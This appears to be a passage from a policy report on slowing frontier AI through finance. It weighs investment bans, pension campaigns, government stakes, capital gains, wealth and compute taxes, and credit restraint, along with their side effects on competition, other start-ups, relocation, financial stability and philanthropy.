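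The funding totals do not separate the effect of the ban from the effects of the slump and the state's investment. The ban probably had little effect on frontier AI. American labs still lead, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that China significantly narrowed the gap over the previous year. DeepSeek built its early models with money from a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Alibaba pays for its models from its own business. Neither depended on American venture investors. A ban could hurt a small Chinese start-up much more, especially one that wants American customers.

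### Pension savings and domestic technology

Other governments are trying to attract investment. In July 2023 eleven British pension providers promised to aim to invest 5% of their main workplace funds in unlisted shares by 2030. The Association of British Insurers reported that they held £793 million of such shares in early 2024, or 0.36% of those funds. A year later they held about £1.6 billion, or 0.6%.

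In May 2025 seventeen providers made a broader promise to invest 10% in private assets by 2030, half of it in Britain. The government expected this to release £50 billion. Infrastructure, property and private loans count towards the target, so the money could go to a data centre or a wind farm rather than an AI start-up.

If the providers invested the £25 billion evenly over five years, with a tenth going to venture capital and half of that to AI, British AI companies would get £250 million (about $340 million) a year. That is 2.4% of the $13.8 billion in venture capital that the OECD says they raised in 2025.

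Governments elsewhere in Europe have sought similar promises. French institutions pledged €6 billion to technology funds for 2020-2022 and about €7 billion more for 2023-2026, and German companies and institutions pledged €12 billion by 2030. The European Union put €410 million into its VentureEU programme and hoped to attract another €2.1 billion, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). Most of these figures are pledges, which can include money that institutions would have invested anyway.

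Europe has not clearly caught up. In 2016 the EU, which then included Britain, had about 16% as much venture investment as the United States. In 2025 AI companies in the EU and Britain raised about 15% as much as American ones. The first figure covers every industry and the second only AI, so the comparison is rough.

Canada has large, professionally run pension funds, and its government has pressed them to invest more at home. An earlier federal programme, begun in 2013, put C$390 million into venture funds and attracted about C$904 million of private money. Canadian pension managers have since made much larger AI investments than most British ones. PSP Investments led a $500 million round for the Canadian AI company Cohere in 2024, but the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested in the American company Anthropic the following year. Because they have to pay pensions, these funds usually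 look for the best return, and in AI they have often found it in the United States.

*Tax Entrepreneurship CfE*, the British government's request for evidence on tax and start-ups, describes the main problem as a "capital allocation challenge" rather than a lack of savings. OECD figures are consistent with this, showing that British investors put $20.7 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, $6.9 billion more than British AI companies raised.

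Bringing that $6.9 billion home could reduce funding for American AI companies, but the amount is less than 4% of the $194 billion they raised, and investors elsewhere would probably replace part of it.

### Government stakes in AI companies

Pension funds invest for a return, but a government that owned shares in an AI lab might also want to influence how the lab develops AI. Senator Sanders's bill would transfer half the shares of large AI companies to a fund run by a seven-member commission. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fund would pay the public directly as it grew. The companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. President Trump's discussions with AI companies had produced no public details by July 2026.

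The fund's half of Anthropic would be worth about $750 billion at the company's IPO valuation. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, every American would receive about $90 a year from Anthropic's shares alone. Politicians who wanted to slow the company would then have to explain to voters why doing so was worth a smaller payment.

Ownership gives a government more power over a lab but also a financial reason not to use it. Suppose a six-month delay to a new model would reduce a lab's value by $20 billion and prevent $8 billion of expected harm to the public. A government that owned none of the lab and considered only the public harm would want the delay. If it owned half the lab, it would lose $10 billion to prevent $8 billion of harm, so it might allow the release. If the expected harm were $15 billion, the government would still want the delay, but private owners who bore little of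 the harm would not.

Governments that take stakes in companies mostly do so to promote growth. The Congressional Research Service reports that Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support its own AI start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI. Chinese state investors often receive decision-making rights, but Beijing wants its AI companies to catch up with American ones. When the American government approved the sale of U.S. Steel in 2025, it took a "golden share", which gives it a veto over certain decisions without a share of the profits. It used this power to keep a plant running.

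Norway shows that a state can profit from an industry and still restrain it. The government owns 67% of the oil company Equinor and continues to license new drilling despite its climate goals. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, it used its regulatory powers to order producers, including private ones, to pump less. A higher oil price also served its financial interests.

A government fund's stake in an AI lab would be more likely to slow AI if the law gave the fund a duty to prevent serious harm and didn't tie its budget or its managers' pay to the lab's share price. Without such a duty, the fund would probably behave like any other large shareholder. Its stake could even speed the lab up, because lenders and customers may assume that the government won't let a company it owns fail.

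### How closely each measure can target frontier training

Only a few companies train frontier models, and each training run takes a great deal of compute. A precise policy would affect those runs without affecting a hospital's AI software or Tern.

| Measure | How it selects companies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tax relief for chosen uses | Size and type of business | Frontier labs are too large to qualify |
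| Ban on investment in China | Nationality and technology | Labs there have other sources of money |
| Pension campaigns | Home country and type of asset | Fund managers look for the best return |
| Government stakes | Ownership of particular companies | The state may want faster growth |

A tax relief could reach the largest labs only if lawmakers removed its size limits, which would make it far more expensive. The compute thresholds in the American investment rules come closest to targeting frontier training specifically, but the rules restrict only the investor, so the company can still train with money from other sources. The Treasury now proposes to drop the thresholds.

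Pension campaigns are the least precise of these policies. A minister can ask pension funds to invest more in British technology, but a pension manager cannot easily control whether a company spends the money on research or sales.

A government with enough votes in an AI company could steer its research very precisely, for example by electing directors who favoured Larsen and Dean's limit on capabilities research. Those directors would still owe duties to the company and its other shareholders, who might sue. A law could impose the same limit on every lab in the country without the government having to buy shares.

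## Side effects of using finance to slow AI

A tax or credit squeeze strong enough to slow AI by months would also change who leads the field, what else investors fund and where companies build. The most likely harm is to small start-ups outside AI, which depend more on taxed investors than frontier labs do. The common warning that AI work would move abroad is weak for the small taxes now before Congress, but stronger for a tax large enough to cause a long delay.

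### Independent labs against Google and Meta

Capital gains tax makes people less willing to buy new shares in a lab, but it hardly affects a company that invests its own profits. Suppose an investor buys $100 of a lab's new shares and sells them just over a year later for $110. At a 23.8% rate she earns 7.6% after tax, and at 40.8% she earns 5.9%.

Suppose Google has $100 of spare profit. If it pays a dividend now, a shareholder taxed at 23.8% keeps $76.20. If it invests the money at 10% and pays her $110 a year later, she keeps $83.82, or 10% more. At a 40.8% rate she would keep $59.20 now or $65.12 later, again 10% more. As long as Congress taxes dividends and gains at the same rate, as it mostly does now, a higher rate gives Google no reason to invest less.

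A higher rate could help Google and Meta overtake independent labs. The effect on OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be small, because most of their recent investors don't pay the individual rate. A new lab funded by wealthy individuals would be at a greater disadvantage.

Large technology companies also need outside money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Capital gains tax doesn't affect that debt. A credit squeeze would affect Google and Meta directly, but they can borrow more cheaply than smaller companies and have other businesses to fall back on.

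A compute tax would apply to all of these companies, though not always equally. A tax on the purchase price of AI chips would favor Google, which designs its own. If chips that cost $3 billion to make sell for $10 billion, a 26% tax would come to $2.6 billion for a lab that buys them, but only $780 million for a company that gets similar chips at cost. Google's advantage would be smaller than this because it pays its manufacturing partners a margin. Congress could remove the advantage by taxing computing power instead of price.

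Some people who want slower AI might welcome fewer competitors, since a government can supervise three companies more easily than ten. But if Google and Meta decided to race, they could keep spending through a funding shortage that would stop a smaller lab.

### Medicine, energy and AI safety start-ups

A general rise in capital gains tax would apply to investors in every kind of start-up, and it would hurt some start-ups more than the AI labs. Investors in a new drug, for example, may wait ten years for a sale, and the longer the wait, the more of the final price is taxable gain. If the rate rose to 40.8%, a taxed investor who wants 15% a year after tax would pay 19% less for shares she expected to hold for ten years, compared with 14% less over the five years assumed earlier.

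These companies were already struggling to raise money in 2026. At Series A, investors valued AI companies roughly twice as highly as others (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 were selling at a median discount of 59%.

Newer venture managers, who often back unfashionable companies, were short of money too. Carta reports that three firms raised nearly half of all new venture money in the first half of 2026. Managers with fewer than four funds raised less than 10%, down from about a third over the previous decade. A tax that drove away a few wealthy limited partners would barely affect those three firms, but it could stop a small manager from raising a fund.

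AI safety start-ups are vulnerable for the same reason. A company that sells safety tests is small and risky, and most of its potential investors are angels and venture funds. A higher general rate could therefore reduce commercial safety work more than it slows the frontier labs.

The QSBS exemption would protect many small companies. If Congress raised the general rate to 40.8% and kept the exemption, an investor would save up to 40.8 cents on each dollar of exempt gain instead of 23.8 cents. Some money might then move from larger companies to small ones that qualify. A drug developer or energy company that needs a $100 million round would not qualify, because it would exceed the exemption's asset limit.

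Yearly taxes on unrealised gains or wealth would dilute founders who had to sell shares to pay them. Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025), in *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, estimate that a 2% annual wealth tax dilutes founders about as much as a tax on unrealised gains. But a wealth tax gives no refund when a company loses value, so it doesn't share the founder's risk.

A tax limited to AI could help start-ups in other fields. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrated AI investment could divert money from the rest of the economy in the near term. If the tax made AI less profitable, some investors would look at medicine or energy instead. The benefit might be modest, since an investor who wants a stake in Anthropic might prefer other large companies to a drug start-up.

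### Whether AI work would move abroad

ITIF argues that an American compute tax would not slow AI worldwide, because companies would build their data centres elsewhere. It says they are already looking abroad as American officials resist new sites, and it names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as alternatives.

A chip shortage would strengthen the argument. If factories are selling every advanced chip they can make, other buyers will take the ones American companies don't buy, and the world's total computing power won't change.

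ITIF's claim that work would move abroad is hard to reconcile with its warning that the tax would discourage adoption in the United States. If companies can cheaply move their computing to Brazil, American customers can use it from there, and the tax will do little to slow development or adoption. If moving is expensive, adoption may slow, but so will development.

#### Inventors and wealthy owners

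Taxes seem to affect where top inventors live much more when they are foreigners than when they are citizens. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) tracked inventors' locations from 1977 and focused on the top 1% by number and value of patents. Its estimates imply that a country that lets people keep 10% less of each extra dollar of income loses about 0.3% of its own top inventors and about 10% of its foreign ones.

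The second figure matters for American AI because the industry employs many immigrants. More than half of American start-ups worth at least $1 billion had immigrant founders, according to a study cited by UCLA Anderson Review. However, Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's tax rate when their employer did more of its research there, which should help keep researchers at labs based in San Francisco. Their study measured responses to income tax, so it is only a rough guide to capital gains tax.

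Higher taxes on wealthy owners may lead some of them to emigrate. In 2022 Norway raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and raised its tax on dividends. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) compared households worth more than 100 million kroner (about $10 million) with less wealthy ones whose average wealth tax rate barely changed. The richer group's annual emigration rate rose from 0.2% to more than 2%.

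About 41% of those who left owned an active company. Their companies' revenue fell by 12.6% relative to that of companies whose owners stayed, perhaps because managing a business from another country is harder. In Blandhol's model, the reform reduces Norwegian output by 1.3% in the long run, but adding a 1% tax on the value of an emigrant's company would keep enough productive owners at home to turn the loss into a small gain.

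The response was weaker in Britain. *Taxation and Migration by the Super-rich* (Advani, Burgherr and Summers, 2025) studied a reform that ended a tax break on foreign income for long-term foreign residents. The reform reduced the share of income they kept by 19%, and their number fell by about 5%. Emigration rose only temporarily. Those who stayed reported about 50% more income and paid about 50% more income tax, so the government probably collected more from the group overall.

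Both studies probably exaggerate how many Americans would leave to escape a federal tax. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and wealthy people who give up citizenship can owe tax on their unrealised gains. A founder who moves from California to Texas escapes only state tax.

#### California's billionaire tax

California came close to testing how founders respond to a wealth tax. Proposition 40, on the November ballot, would have imposed a 5% tax on billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. The Hoover Institution counted six who publicly left between the filing of the proposal and that date. They held $536 billion, nearly 30% of the wealth the tax would have covered. Bove (2026) reports in *Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years* that they included Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

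Economists disagreed about how much the tax would raise. The Hoover Institution expected it to raise $40 billion but leave the state $25 billion worse off overall because of lost income tax. Boll, Saez and Zucman, in *California Billionaires*, expected it to raise about $100 billion with only minor losses of income tax. They estimated that billionaires contributed 2.4% of the state's income tax revenue.

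The Hoover figures imply that California would lose about $65 billion of future income tax, about 16 times the $4.1 billion total that its billionaires paid in 2025. The loss could be that large only if many people left permanently, or if those who left would have paid much more tax in future.

The number of billionaires in California rose from 239 in January to 253 in May, according to Bove. The proposal may still have had an effect, because a boom in AI shares can create new billionaires faster than old ones leave. Whether companies and researchers moved matters more for the pace of AI, and Google stayed in the state after its founders left.

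California voters rejected the wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2% after opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax*, 2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets unless voters reverse it (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). California is therefore evidence of how some billionaires responded to the threat of a tax, but not of how many would have left if they had had to pay it.

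Opponents also feared a lasting effect on new companies. CalTax's *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* quotes the tax analyst Jared Walczak, who argued that founders might avoid California because they expected more wealth taxes. Massachusetts tried to exploit this worry by courting Californian founders. Y Combinator, which funds very young start-ups, considered opening an office near MIT, but its chief executive said "we want to go where the engineering talent is" (Accounting Today's *Boston seizes on California billionaire tax to lure AI talent*).

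Research on start-ups supports that explanation. Guzman's *Go West Young Firm* found that companies that moved to Silicon Valley later raised more money, produced more patents and earned more revenue. Most start-ups still don't move there, possibly because moving is costly for the founders themselves. A cluster of researchers is therefore hard for a rival city to copy, and a modest tax may not break it up.

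#### Chips, power and staff

A tax on American data centres is easier to avoid than a tax on American researchers, because staff can stay in San Francisco while their models train on another continent. Chips already in a data centre are still expensive to move, and a new site needs buildings, cooling and a large power supply. The American government also restricts exports of advanced chips, which gives it some control over where companies can build.

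A data centre that earned $10 billion a year in rent over the five-year life of its chips would owe $1.5 billion in total under a 3% tax on that rent. If building abroad delayed the opening by six months, the owner could lose up to $5 billion in rent, so the tax alone would not justify the move. A 26% tax would cost $13 billion, which could make building abroad worthwhile.

Relocation is therefore a greater risk for the taxes that would slow AI most. If a tax would otherwise cut compute by 20%, but half of the lost compute reappeared abroad, the delay would fall from three months to six weeks. Countries could prevent some of this relocation by adopting the tax together. A tax based on where customers live would also be harder to avoid, but it would mainly affect the use of finished models.

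So far, state restrictions provide little evidence about whether limits on AI push investment abroad. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for the largest data centres in July 2026, according to Carta, and data centre operators warned that investment would go elsewhere. That investment could move to another US state rather than abroad.

### Debt and the risk of a crash

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that trouble in one part of AI financing could spread, partly because of the scale of the borrowing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' AI bonds make up about 8% of all bonds issued in 2026 by companies with good credit ratings. The cloud companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion.

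Much of the risk is hard to see. Suppose a special purpose vehicle borrows $8 billion from insurers and private credit funds, buys $10 billion of chips and rents them to a lab. A technology company guarantees the rent, but neither it nor the lab records the loan as its own debt. If the lab fails, the technology company has to pay the rent on top of its other losses. If the technology company can't pay either, the lenders may have to sell used chips when there are few buyers.

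Officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, have also warned that such arrangements expose insurers and private credit funds to the large cloud companies (Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026)).

Restraining the boom early could limit the damage, because companies would have signed fewer contracts and borrowed less by the time investors lost confidence. The Bank says cloud companies' AI bond issuance is more than doubling in 2026. If it doubled again in 2027, they would borrow about as much that year as in all the earlier years of the boom combined. The Congressional Research Service notes that canals, railways and the internet all attracted too much investment before prices fell, sometimes harming the wider economy.

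A sudden restraint on AI could itself cause a crash. A large compute tax would reduce the profits that labs and data centres expect, but they would still owe the same rent and interest. The Bank warns that these commitments could become hard to meet if investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue for any reason. A long notice period would not remove the danger, because share prices would fall when the government announced the tax.

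A small tax on new projects, rising on a published schedule, would be safer than a large one that also applied to existing data centres. Congress could also let companies deduct less interest, which would discourage borrowing more than investment in general. Nobody has tested either approach on an industry like AI. So far the Bank of England has found only limited spillovers from swings in AI shares, and it considers the British financial system resilient.

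Slower AI investment could also help other borrowers. The Bank thinks AI's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. If so, a smaller boom would make loans slightly cheaper for governments, households and other companies.

### Delayed share sales and founders' donations

Higher capital gains tax rates encourage people to keep their shares. A founder who sells $1 billion of shares that cost her almost nothing now keeps $762 million after tax, and her new investments must grow by 31% to get back to $1 billion. At a 40.8% rate, she would keep $592 million and need 69% growth. If she can borrow against her shares, she may never need to sell. Bove reports that unrealised gains make up more than 80% of Californian billionaires' wealth.

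Economists widely agree that people time their sales to reduce tax, but disagree on how much revenue this costs. If the capital gains tax rate rose from 23.8% to 40.8%, the government would collect more unless taxable gains fell by at least 42%. Taxing gains when an owner dies would reduce the advantage of waiting to sell.

Delaying share sales could slow the creation of new companies, including those outside AI, because former employees often use the proceeds to found start-ups or invest in their friends' companies. The delay doesn't directly take money from a lab, because a shareholder who sells to another investor keeps the money.

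A higher capital gains tax can make donating shares more attractive. Suppose a founder has $100 of shares that cost her almost nothing. She would keep $76 after tax if she sold them, so giving them to charity costs her $76, before any income tax deduction. At a 40.8% rate, it would cost her only $59. The charity can sell the shares and generally owes no capital gains tax.

Taxes on wealth or unrealised gains could instead reduce the amount she has left to give. Suppose a founder has pledged 80% of a $10 billion shareholding that cost her almost nothing and doesn't change in value:

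| Tax before the donation | Shareholding left | Donation at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| One-time 5% wealth tax | $9.5 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 23.8% tax on unrealised gains | $7.6 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 2% annual wealth tax for ten years | $8.2 billion | $6.5 billion |

She could avoid most of the reduction by donating early, and an annual tax gives her a reason to do so. Charities would then receive the money sooner, but she would give up her votes in the company. She could also keep the donation at $8 billion and pay the tax from her own share, except under the tax on unrealised gains, which would take more than the $2 billion she had planned to keep.

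There is little direct evidence about how such taxes affect giving. The Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' group, argues that state capital gains taxes drive donors away, and cites Jeff Bezos's move from Washington state to Florida. In 2025 one of his funds gave $11.25 million to Florida charities and $7.5 million to Washington ones. That example concerns which state receives the money and doesn't show that Bezos gave less overall.

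For AI safety groups that rely on donations, the labs' share prices may matter more than the tax on founders. If a policy cut a lab's value by a third, a pledge of 80% of a founder's shares would also lose a third of its value. The government could replace the lost money with a small part of its tax revenue, but only if it chose to fund safety research.

### The strength of the evidence

In the table, "strong" means researchers broadly agree on the direction of the effect, "moderate" means related studies or market data support it, and "weak" means the claim rests mainly on reasoning or a few examples.

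| Side effect | Higher capital gains tax | Compute or data centre tax | Tax on billionaires' wealth or unrealised gains | Tighter credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Favours companies that invest their own profits (moderate) | May favour companies with their own chips (weak) | Dilutes founders of independent labs (weak) | Favours large companies that borrow cheaply (moderate) |
| Other start-ups | Less money, especially for small companies (moderate) | May release money for other industries (weak) | Founders keep smaller stakes (moderate) | Less money for most start-ups (moderate) |
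| Relocation | Few citizens leave, more foreign inventors may (moderate) | Small at low rates, larger at high ones (weak) | Some owners leave, but companies often stay (moderate) | Little effect if credit tightens worldwide (weak) |
| Financial stability | Little direct effect (weak) | Safer if early and gradual than if sudden (weak) | Forced sales could lower share prices (weak) | Could spread losses among lenders (moderate) |
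| Share sales and donations | Delays sales (strong) and makes giving shares cheaper (weak) | Lower share prices shrink pledges (weak) | Shrinks pledges unless founders give early (weak) | Lower share prices shrink pledges (weak) |
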